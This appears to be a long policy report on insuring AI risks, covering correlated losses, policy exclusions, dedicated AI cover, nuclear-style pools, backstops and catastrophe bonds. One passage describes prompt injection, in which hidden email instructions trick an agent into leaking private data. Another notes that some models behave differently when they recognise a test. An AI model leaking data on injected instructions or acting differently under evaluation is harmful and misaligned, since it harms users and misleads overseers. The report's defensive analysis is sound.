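Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. The insurer must be able to pay a once-in-200-years loss, and its investors want a 10% yearly return on the capital they put at risk. The table compares independent losses with losses that all come from one failure of a shared model.

| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
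|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | About $31 million | About $1 billion |
| Once-in-200-years claims | $190 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly return on that capital | $9 million | $990 million |
| Premium per policyholder, before expenses | $109,000 | $1.09 million |

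The expected loss per policyholder is $100,000 in both columns. A customer pays 9% more than that if losses are independent, but nearly 11 times as much if a failure is shared. Few companies would spend $1.09 million a year on $10 million of cover. If the insurer charged only $109,000 to cover a shared failure, it would make a profit in 99 years out of 100 on average, but in the other year it would owe about 92 times that year's premiums.

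Even a little correlation has a large effect. If a tenth of each policyholder's risk came from the shared model and the rest from independent faults, the standard deviation would be about $317 million, ten times what it would be if all losses were independent. But the capital rule would not account for the shared failure, because it would then be a once-in-1,000-years event.

An insurer with other business can charge less than the premium in the right-hand column. A global reinsurer that also covers hurricanes needs less extra capital, because a model failure and a severe hurricane are unlikely to occur in the same year. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, still thinks that insurers cannot afford one mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Leung and colleagues add that hurricane losses rise with wind speed, and that model failures have no equivalent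 physical measure. Reinsurers cannot manage the risk without knowing how much AI exposure they already have, and at present they usually don't know.

### Silent cover

Silent cover is cover for AI losses under a policy that neither names nor excludes AI. Whether an older policy pays often depends on words that its drafters chose with people in mind. National Law Review gives several examples:

- General liability insurance covers accidental injury and damage. An insurer might dispute whether harm from an AI system is an accident in the policy's sense.
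- Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in skilled services. An insurer might argue that relying on a model's answer involves no professional judgement.
- Employment practices insurance covers discrimination claims. Many policies do not clearly address decisions that software makes without a manager.

Cyber policies have similar gaps. After the Hugging Face break-in, an analysis with input from about 700 security chiefs advised them to check how their policies define "user". According to CSIS, a definition limited to employees and contractors might leave out the acts of a rogue AI agent.

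A single event can also fall under several policies. If criminals use a faked video of an executive to obtain a bank transfer, a cyber policy with a deepfake extension may pay for the investigation. Reimbursement for the stolen money depends on the wording of a separate crime policy.

Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026, meaning that policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. News reports repeat the figure, and one credits it to Aon, but these are probably all the same estimate, since three Aon employees contributed to Trout and colleagues' report. A high share is plausible because few companies have bought dedicated cover.

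Silent cover often suits the customer. *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, a lawyers' guide in Bloomberg Law, notes that many traditional policies promise broad cover and have no AI exclusion. But the insurer collects no premium for the risk and cannot see when thousands of customers start to depend on the same model. Insurers had the same problem with cyber attacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused large losses under policies written for other risks, and Lloyd's then required insurers to state in their property reinsurance contracts whether they covered cyber losses.

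### Sublimits and the meaning of one event

An insurer can keep covering AI but limit how much it pays by setting a sublimit, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss within a larger policy. If each of the 1,000 policies in the earlier example had a $500,000 sublimit for AI, the insurer would owe at most $500 million after a shared failure instead of $10 billion. Each customer would have to pay the other $9.5 million itself. Insurers that add AI to existing policies typically attach sublimits or similar conditions, according to Jia and colleagues.

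A sublimit caps an insurer's loss on a policy only if the policy clearly defines what counts as one loss. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 500 customers the same wrong advice and each loses $100,000. The company's policy has a retention of $250,000 per claim and a limit of $10 million. If a court treats the losses as 500 claims, each is smaller than the retention, so the insurer pays nothing. If the court treats them as one claim for $50 million, the insurer pays the full $10 million.

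After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers fought over whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. To decide whether losses belong to one event, courts often look at how close together they are in time and place. That test is little help when one faulty model gives bad answers in many countries over several months. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should specify what links losses into one event, for example by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

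### Exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. They took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Form | What it removes from a liability policy |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
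| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. Trout and colleagues consider this definition workable for an exclusion, but note that it does not distinguish a program that writes a paragraph from an agent that moves money. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

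Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in products that incorporate it. Leung and colleagues checked 55 kinds of AI threat against the public wording of 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged that one Berkley form excludes 39 of the threats. On a narrow reading, the Verisk forms exclude only three, though a court could read them much more broadly.

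Because Berkley's exclusion includes the word "alleged," even a false claim could trigger it. If a patient sues a clinic and wrongly asserts that it used AI to read a scan, the insurer could refuse to defend the clinic. The wording of other exclusions also affects what they cover. Bloomberg Law contrasts exclusions of claims "for" an AI loss with exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output. If a delivery company uses AI to plan its routes and a driver hits a pedestrian, the second wording gives the insurer a better argument for refusing to pay. Courts have yet to test these exclusions.

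#### How far exclusions have spread

Counts of AI exclusions can overstate how many insurers have filed them, because insurers file separately in each state. According to CSIS, state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, and more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed exclusions in 2026. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Sixty insurers that each filed in 40 states would produce 2,400 filings.

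A filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion, but does not mean that any customer's policy contains one. AIG told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Hindustan Times (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*), that it adopts the standard forms automatically. It has also said it has no current plans to use the exclusion. According to the Bloomberg Law guide, the use of AI exclusions has been limited so far, and customers should worry more about older exclusions for cyber attacks, professional services or data loss, which insurers can also apply to AI.

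CSIS presents a chart as further evidence of the retreat, but the evidence is weak. The chart sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "excluded". It adapts work that Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions existed. Many of the combinations are also excluded simply because different policies cover different risks. Employment practices insurance, for example, is not meant to cover a product recall, whether or not AI caused it.

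Insurers can defend exclusions on the grounds that, without them, an insurer that cannot price AI has to cover the risk for nothing or turn away every customer that uses it. But an exclusion also stops the insurer from learning from claims. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look for other insurers.

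### Policies written for AI

A small market now sells cover that names AI explicitly:

| Seller | What the policy covers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed level |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages from AI errors, hallucinations and breaches of regulation |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents, including hallucinations, copyright infringement and data leaks |
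| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, misuse of others' content and breaches of the EU's AI Act |

The AXA XL cover is an addition to a cyber policy and applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. A firm that only uses ChatGPT would not qualify. The restriction is understandable, because an insurer can inspect a model that its customer controls, but it excludes most businesses.

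#### Performance triggers

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Its experts evaluate the system, and the insurer and the client agree on a measure such as an error rate. Suppose a software firm guarantees its customers that a tool will misread no more than 2% of invoices and promises to pay $20 for every error above that. If the tool misreads 3% of a million invoices, the firm owes $200,000, and the insurer reimburses it. Nobody has to prove negligence or explain why the model failed.

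Other insurers are trying parametric triggers, which pay a preset amount when a specified event occurs. *Insights*, an article for actuaries by Eling, Jia and Wang, points out that these triggers make claims simple. However, the preset amount may not match the loss. For example, a policy that pays $1 million for a day's outage would not cover a hospital's losses but would exceed a small shop's.

#### Pricing from tests

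Since claims records go out of date with each new model, Trout and colleagues propose using test results instead. Suppose testers find 20 harmful errors in 10,000 conversations with a customer service agent that will handle a million conversations a year. The insurer would expect about 2,000 such errors a year, and if one in 100 leads to a $5,000 claim, the expected annual loss is $100,000. Given sampling error alone, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $60,000 to $155,000. The share of errors that lead to claims is even less certain, because a test cannot measure it.

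Pricing AI cover from test results suits frequent, small failures, because an insurer can soon compare its estimate with actual claims. Disasters are too rare for that check, so the estimate keeps the weaknesses of all AI testing, including that some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Some risks also call for a design change before an insurer sets a price. An agent is especially vulnerable if it can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages outside the company. A stranger can then hide instructions in an email and trick the agent into leaking the data. Filters stop about 95% of known attacks, but an attacker who tried 20 times would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt were independent. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the agent's three abilities. They found no public product that appears to price this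 weakness directly.

#### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC ties its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it introduced in 2025 and revises every quarter. To be certified, a company must adopt specific safeguards and reach set scores in quarterly outside tests. The safeguards against hallucinations include citations that users can follow and filters that check answers against sources.

Other standards leave more decisions to the company. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the management of AI systems in general. It requires organisations to define how they will check a system but does not mention hallucinations. Guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends ways to measure and reduce hallucinations but is voluntary. A detailed standard gives an underwriter more to check, but it also requires more of the customer and has to be revised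 often.

This favourable comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC. They disclose that conflict, list AIUC-1's disadvantages and had other contributors review the comparison. AIUC profits from selling policies, and a standard that was hard to meet would leave it with fewer customers. Its best reason to keep the standard strict is that insurers who lost money on its policies would stop backing it. That pressure would work slowly for rare disasters, which might not happen for many years.

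#### What the policies leave out

According to Bloomberg Law, some dedicated AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, so a customer that switches to a newer model mid-year could lose its cover. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Since developers cannot fully explain frontier models either, an insurer could use that exclusion against almost any claim involving one.

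Trout and colleagues advise insurers to leave the largest gap in cover deliberately, by excluding losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the model, including outages, hidden defects and hallucinations. This would protect insurers from the $10 billion loss in the earlier example, but it would also remove much of what a buyer of hallucination cover probably expects, because hallucinations often originate in the supplier's model. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own setup caused an error. None of the products that Leung and colleagues studied covers a single model failure that affects many policyholders.

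Insurers' AI coverage also bears little relation to recorded harm. Leung and colleagues examined 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 in a companion study. Seven products cover model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the study found no drift incidents. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent kind of incident. Drift is probably more common than this suggests, because companies rarely announce that their software has become less accurate. Still, insurers seem to prefer risks they can measure. Outsiders can't check whether insurers price even those correctly, because no seller has published detailed claims results.

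### Capacity against exposure

The dedicated policies are small compared with the losses a frontier developer could cause. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC and Munich Re up to $50 million. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement and 0.03% of the $1 trillion disaster in the earlier examples.

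Several insurers can share a large risk by stacking their policies, with each paying only after the ones below it have run out. Twenty $50 million policies would provide $1 billion of cover. But the insurers may depend on the same few reinsurers, which would not accept the same developer's risk 20 times. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

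Anthropic similarly warns in its registration statement for selling shares, quoted in National Law Review, that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company has a legal reason to describe its risks broadly, but the low coverage limits insurers offer support the claim. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful, and think business customers could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and policy wording.

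A small policy may still reassure investors and regulators, because an outside insurer has examined the developer's system and put some of its own money at stake. But the policy is much weaker evidence about disasters than about routine errors, since an insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same $50 million whether the damage is $100 million or $100 billion.

#### Captives

A company that cannot buy enough insurance can insure itself through a subsidiary, called a captive, which may pass some of the risk to outside reinsurers. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks. AI companies have also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

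Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive, an insurer it owns, and the captive buys $300 million of reinsurance for losses above that amount. If the developer then owes $1.5 billion, the captive pays the first $500 million, the reinsurers pay the next $300 million and the developer has to find the other $700 million, so only the reinsurers' $300 million comes from outside the group.

A captive therefore adds little capacity, which is why CSIS calls it a "balance sheet partition". It does ensure that the company, which might otherwise spend everything on computing power, sets money aside before a loss. The group also still has a strong reason to avoid losses, because it bears most of them itself. But no outsider has to agree that the premium is high enough, so a developer that underestimates its own risk will put too little money into its captive.

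### Whether the alarm is exaggerated

Many of those who describe a gap in AI insurance would profit from filling it. AIUC, Testudo and Munich Re sell dedicated policies, and Testudo also produced the count showing a 978% rise in AI lawsuits. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it gains little when insurers withdraw. In a Geneva Association survey, which did not commit respondents to buying anything, more than 90% of businesses wanted AI cover and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The association calls this willingness surprisingly high and warns that it should be interpreted cautiously.

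In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Several kinds of liability insurance already cover AI without mentioning it. They expect dedicated AI cover to grow like cyber insurance, which went from a few small policies to a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. They also recommend dealing with each kind of AI liability separately, because difficulty insuring one, such as copyright claims, need not affect cover for another, such as injuries.

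Their case is strong for ordinary losses. If a doctor relies on a faulty AI summary and a patient is injured, the harm is a familiar kind, and malpractice insurers know roughly what such injuries cost. The limited use of exclusions so far also supports their case, though that could change as insurers renew policies in 2027.

CSIS argues that AI insurance cannot follow the path of cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature, because businesses are adopting AI much faster and one faulty model could affect thousands of them at once. CSIS overstates how much the risk of simultaneous losses sets AI apart, since NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 showed that ordinary software can also cause them, and the cyber insurance market survived both. But neither event came close to the largest losses feared from AI. If AI insurance grew as large as American cyber insurance is now, a year's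 revenue would pay for about a sixth of a $100 billion disaster.

The disagreement also affects what courts should do. Abraham and Sharkey think judges should expect the insurance market to develop, so a current lack of cover is a poor reason to limit liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, gives more weight to the cost of insurance. He argues that strict liability might make AI safer but still leave the people it protects worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety was worth.

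Leung and colleagues suggest that correlated losses would prove a smaller problem than underwriters fear if a serious failure at a model supplier caused losses at many companies without disrupting the insurance market. The 19 days without Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could serve as a small early test if insurers published the claims that followed.

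## Compulsory cover, industry pools and government backstops

Dedicated policies now offer an AI company up to about $50 million of cover, but the disasters that worry governments could cost a thousand times as much. Nuclear power had a similar gap in the 1950s, when electricity companies would not build reactors without insurance against a severe accident and insurers would not sell them enough. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, now a common model for AI proposals.

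### How Price-Anderson divides a nuclear loss

The Act makes reactor owners responsible for all the damage an accident does to the public, up to a limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains where the money would come from:

1. The owner's own insurance pays the first $500 million for each site.
2. The owners of all 95 covered reactors then pay up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. These payments are called retrospective premiums because they fall due only after an accident.
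3. A 5% surcharge on those payments can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Above that limit the owners owe nothing. Congress decides whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

The site insurance is cheap. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025, or 0.3% of the limit. The industry layer costs nothing until there is an accident. Each reactor then has to pay at most $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take over six years.

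In return for the limit, owners must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which makes it easier for victims to claim than in an ordinary lawsuit. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers know which policies expose them to nuclear losses.

The Act has worked well for modest losses. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But no accident has reached the industry layer, so nobody knows how well that layer would work. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, which would leave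 over $42 billion for Congress to consider. Critics call the limit a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay to insure the worst accidents.

### How terrorism schemes divide a loss

Insurers used to cover terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they excluded it or raised their prices steeply. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare airport paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

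The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the law behind the Treasury's data call, brought insurers back by sharing their losses. As Carpenter and colleagues describe it, each insurer first pays a deductible based on its premiums, and the government pays most of the rest if total losses are large enough. For example, if an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and a 20% deductible has a $1 billion loss, and the government pays 80% of the loss above the deductible, the insurer pays $360 million and the government $640 million. If industry losses stay below a level set by law, the Treasury must later recover much or all of what it paid through a surcharge on commercial policies.

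Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after an IRA bombing campaign had driven reinsurers out of the market. It is a mutual, owned by the insurers who use it. They pay premiums into a common fund, and the British Treasury provides money if the fund runs out. According to CSIS, Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018.

| Scheme | Who pays after the first layer | When they pay |
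|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | All reactor owners | After the accident |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | Mainly the government, which may recover the money from policyholders | After the attack |
| Pool Re | A fund that insurers have built up, then the government | Mostly before the attack |

Trout and colleagues prefer Price-Anderson to the American terrorism scheme, which they call a straight subsidy that may have made insurers and their customers less careful. Carpenter and colleagues point to official reviews that found the private market for terrorism insurance was stronger under the scheme. Both could be right, since cheap public cover can keep insurance available while giving people less reason to reduce the risk.

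### The same layers for AI

In the July 2026 report led by AIUC, which insures AI agents, Trout and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI catastrophes. Private insurers would pay first, frontier developers would share the next layer of losses, and the government would pay any losses above that.

CSIS reads the report as proposing roughly $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. These amounts are best treated as orders of magnitude. The retention matches the nuclear site insurance, and the pool is set at the report's estimate of where private capacity would come under strain. The report labels the proportions in its diagram as illustrative.

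Suppose the pool holds $20 billion and a model causes $60 billion of insured and legally recoverable damage.

| Layer | Pays | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and its insurers | $0.5 billion | 0.8% |
| Industry pool | $20 billion | 33.3% |
| Government, or nobody | $39.5 billion | 65.8% |

If five developers funded the pool equally, each would owe $4 billion. If they could spread their payments as reactor owners can, the pool would pay out only about $3.1 billion a year. If the accident bankrupted the developer responsible, the other four would supply $16 billion and the gap would grow to $43.5 billion. For a $10 billion loss, the pool could pay everything above the retention, so the government would pay nothing.

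The people behind these proposals have a commercial interest in them. Besides AIUC's own staff, the report's contributors include employees of Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic. A backstop would protect insurers from their worst losses, and a limit on liability would protect developers. The CSIS paper is not fully independent of the AIUC report, because Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed AI verifiers, sponsored the paper and a member of its staff contributed to the report.

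#### Who would join

A pool for frontier AI would have very few members. Under Price-Anderson, each reactor carries about 1% of the industry layer, whereas five developers with equal shares would each carry 20%. Google might be able to afford that share, but it could ruin a start-up. If shares were based on revenue instead, a careful large company would pay more than a careless small one.

Membership is also harder to enforce for AI developers than for nuclear operators. A reactor needs a federal licence, which the regulator can revoke, but American developers do not need one to train or release a model. Congress could require developers to carry cover before selling a model in the United States, but that would not reach a foreign developer that publishes its model files for anyone to download, or a company that has since closed.

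The pool's members could not shut out a reckless rival. Trout (2026) explains in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that American insurers have wide protection from competition law, but that this protection does not cover boycotts. The pool could charge the rival more if it could show that the rival was riskier.

#### What would trigger payment

CSIS wants Congress to define in advance what kind of model failure would trigger a government backstop, how large the total loss must be and which official would certify the event. It cites as a warning the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya malware. The parties settled in January 2024, a day before a hearing at New Jersey's Supreme Court.

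AI would create harder cases. Suppose criminals use a model to plan an attack that blacks out several states. The terrorism scheme would not pay if the Treasury secretary decided the attack was an ordinary crime. The AI scheme might not pay either, because the model did what its users asked and so did not "fail". If the law also covered misuse, someone would have to decide how much the model had contributed.

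Insurers have not resolved this problem for cyber attacks. They have at times asked for a federal backstop, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) finds it unclear which attacks the government would consider catastrophic or what it would demand in return.

#### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A reactor stays in one place, and investigators can measure the radiation that escapes from it. Copies of an AI model can run in thousands of businesses at once, and a victim may never learn that a model was involved. Price-Anderson also directs all claims to the reactor's owner, which is simple because the owner runs the plant. But a hospital that uses a model and ignores the developer's warnings shares the blame for any harm that results. If the law sent every claim to the developer, the hospital would have less reason to be careful, unless the developer could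 recover some of the money from the hospital.

AI developers' finances are also more closely linked than reactor owners'. People still need electricity after a nuclear accident, so reactor owners can keep selling it, but a catastrophe caused by one AI developer could destroy confidence in all of them just when each owed the pool $4 billion.

Supporters of the comparison reply that nuclear insurers learned to price a danger with little data. Trout cites a 1981 study of premiums, which implied that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). An official study had estimated one in 20,000, and a 1992 review found the insurers closer to the truth. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island and the premiums may already have reflected the accident. At one in 400, a fleet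 of 95 reactors would have a serious accident about every four years, yet the United States has had no meltdown since 1979. Reactors have become safer, but the insurers' figure would have been a poor forecast of the following decades.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers could also pass some of the risk to investors. A catastrophe bond is an investment that pays a high return unless a specified disaster happens, in which case the investors lose some or all of their money. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose a version for frontier AI:

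1. An AI developer, called the sponsor, sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the entity holds their money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, which serves as its insurance premium.
4. If the trigger event occurs, the entity uses the investors' money to pay for the damage. If it does not, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

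Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that amount to compensate investors for the uncertainty. The developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. At 12%, someone who invested $100 million would receive $12 million a year, against an expected loss of $2 million. With a 2% chance of loss each year, the chance of losing the money within ten years would be about 18%. But if the true chance were above 12% a year, the investor should expect to lose money.

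If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million, less than 1% of the $60 billion loss. Replacing the $20 billion pool with bonds at 12% would cost $2.4 billion a year. Investors might demand a higher rate, because an AI catastrophe would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares.

#### Choosing a trigger without data

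The bond can use one of three kinds of trigger, and each has a serious drawback:

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Pays for losses the developer actually owes | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to a set amount of computing power | Pays quickly | The event may happen without much damage, or the damage without the event |
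| Total AI losses across the industry | Avoids disputes over which developer was responsible | A careful developer's bond can pay out because of a careless rival |

Analysts can test a hurricane bond's proposed trigger against past storms to see how often it would have paid and whether the payments matched the damage. AI bonds cannot be tested this way because there have been no AI catastrophes. The nearest test is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. A trigger based on agents entering an outside company's systems would have paid out in full, although nobody has reported a loss anywhere near $500 million. A trigger based on $1 billion of damage would have paid nothing, and investors would have learned nothing from it about how close the incident came to something worse.

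Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that money is set aside after a technical failure and a court later confirms who is liable. This would protect the money, but victims would still have to wait. They also want each developer's payments to depend on an independent index of its safety practices, but no such index exists yet. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could profit from such a market.

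They argue that even a failed bond sale would be useful, because it would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators have assumed. But investors might equally refuse to buy because they cannot understand the product. Trout and colleagues note that developers know far more about their models than investors do, and that a bond still requires somebody to do a costly risk assessment.

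### Whether insurance makes developers safer

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else will pay for its mistakes, an effect called moral hazard. An insurer can counteract this by inspecting the company, requiring safeguards or charging more for dangerous conduct. Insurance makes the company safer only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, warns that insurance probably will not work without liability. A developer that owes its victims nothing has little to insure, and its insurer has nothing to gain by preventing harm.

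#### The conditions for success

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout reviews cases from many industries and finds that insurers reduce harm most reliably under these conditions:

- The customers are a few large companies, so a thorough inspection of each is worth its cost.
- The danger is a catastrophe that mainly hurts outsiders, not the company's own customers.
- Liability is clear and strict, so that hiring engineers saves more money than hiring lawyers.
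- The insurer specialises in the industry, and ideally its customers own it.
- Few insurers compete, so one that pays for safety research keeps most of the benefit.

Studies of pollution insurance fit the second condition. Insurance against small, frequent spills had little effect on safety or made it worse, while insurance against disasters such as leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced them.

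Trout thinks insurers could do a lot to make frontier AI safer but does not expect the market to achieve this without intervention. A law requiring many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm would achieve little. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for claims before working out the risk. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives.

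Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to each carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes, such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive insurer that covers only its parent company. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few insurers would offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would fail much above $500 million. Even 6% is 20 times the rate for nuclear sites.

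To fill the gap, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual. If they refused, it could make insurers offer the cover through a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone. A $2 billion policy would pay only about 3% of the $60 billion loss, so the main argument for this mandate is the inspections and safeguards that would come with it.

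Trout works for AIUC, which could benefit from compulsory insurance, but says that the research came before that job and that AIUC did not fund it.

#### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

The best example for Trout's case is the body that American reactor operators founded after 1979 to inspect one another's plants. Reactor owners must belong to it to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and its inspections affect the premium. It once helped force out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%, but federal regulation also became stricter, so the mutual does not account for the whole decline.

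The same history is a reason not to rely on a retrospective pool. In 1975 Congress made nuclear operators share the cost of large accidents, and private insurers already covered and inspected the plants, but neither arrangement prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Trout acknowledges that the operators began to police one another seriously only after that accident, once they were also paying premiums to a mutual in advance. AI developers who would each owe $4 billion only after a disaster might also put off thinking about one.

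#### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In 2012, American officials hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and reward companies for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that this largely did not happen. Most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower the premium. They relied on questionnaires, which can show that a company encrypts its data but not that it does so properly.

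Competition made the problem worse. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain that brokers and clients pressed for light assessments, and an insurer that insisted on a thorough one could lose the customer. After a breach, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes kept investigators' findings off the record because victims might use them in court. This reduced legal costs but also kept insurers from learning which safeguards had failed. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems in AI insurance and would rather have regulators require audits, tests and incident reports.

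Trout replies that even crude prices help, because a premium that rises with the size of a company's operations discourages reckless expansion. Cyber insurers have also improved, and many now scan their customers' systems continuously and require measures such as multi-factor authentication. Cyber insurance has been profitable, with claims at 32.4% of premiums in 2017, the year of NotPetya. This means that insurers charged enough to cover their claims, but it doesn't show that their customers became safer.

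The timing of the improvement also supports the sceptics. According to Insurance Business's *Why this soft market could be the most dangerous yet for cyber*, insurers sharply tightened their requirements between 2020 and 2022, after a surge in ransomware claims. Competition has since returned, and PLUS (2025), a professional association for liability insurers, warns that many insurers are charging less than their own data justify. If insurers tighten their requirements only after heavy losses, they will act too late to help prevent an AI catastrophe.

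This evidence is strongest against a broad mandate, with many insurers competing for thousands of customers. It is weaker against Trout's plan for one specialist insurer and a few developers, because the developers could not threaten to move to a less demanding insurer. But a single insurer would still have to find out which safeguards work, and if it were a mutual, the developers who owned it might agree to be lenient with one another. A regulator would need to check the insurer's standards.

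### The price of public protection

A pool and a backstop can weaken a developer's reasons for caution even when they pay victims more. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-500 chance each year of causing the $60 billion loss, and a safeguard costing $40 million a year would halve that chance. The table leaves out damage to the developer's reputation.

| Arrangement | What the developer pays towards the loss | Yearly value of the safeguard to the developer |
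|---|---|---|
| No scheme | Its entire $50 billion | $50 million |
| Pool and free backstop, with liability limited | $0.5 billion retention and $4 billion pool share | $4.5 million |
| Pool and backstop with fees based on its own risk | $0.5 billion retention, after paying fees for the rest | $60 million |

The developer would buy the safeguard if there were no scheme, but not if the scheme were free. Lowering the developer's fee when it became safer would restore the incentive. A flat fee would not, because the developer would pay the same whatever it did. Trout makes this criticism of the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel.

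Risk-based fees are only as accurate as the probability estimates used to set them. If officials thought the safeguard would reduce the chance from only 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, it would save the developer about $6.5 million a year, too little to persuade the developer to adopt it. The government could avoid this problem by making the safeguard a condition of joining. It would then need good evidence that the safeguard works, but not an exact estimate of the danger. Trout and colleagues add that the government could offer something in return, such as summary results from its classified tests of frontier models, which no private insurer could produce.

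### What each proposal would achieve

| Proposal | Compensation after a $60 billion loss | Deterrence | Information | Availability of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory $2 billion policy from a mutual | $2 billion | Good if the mutual is strict | Inspections and shared incident data | Creates cover that insurers now refuse to sell |
| Retrospective industry pool | Up to $20 billion, perhaps over years | Weak, because rivals pay most of the bill | Little before a disaster | Does not depend on insurers' willingness to sell |
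| Government backstop | Up to $39.5 billion above the other layers | Harmful if free, better with conditions or risk-based fees | Whatever the government demands in return | Helps insurers keep selling after a disaster |
| Catastrophe bonds | About $0.5 billion | Depends on a credible safety index | A market price for one narrowly defined risk | A small addition |

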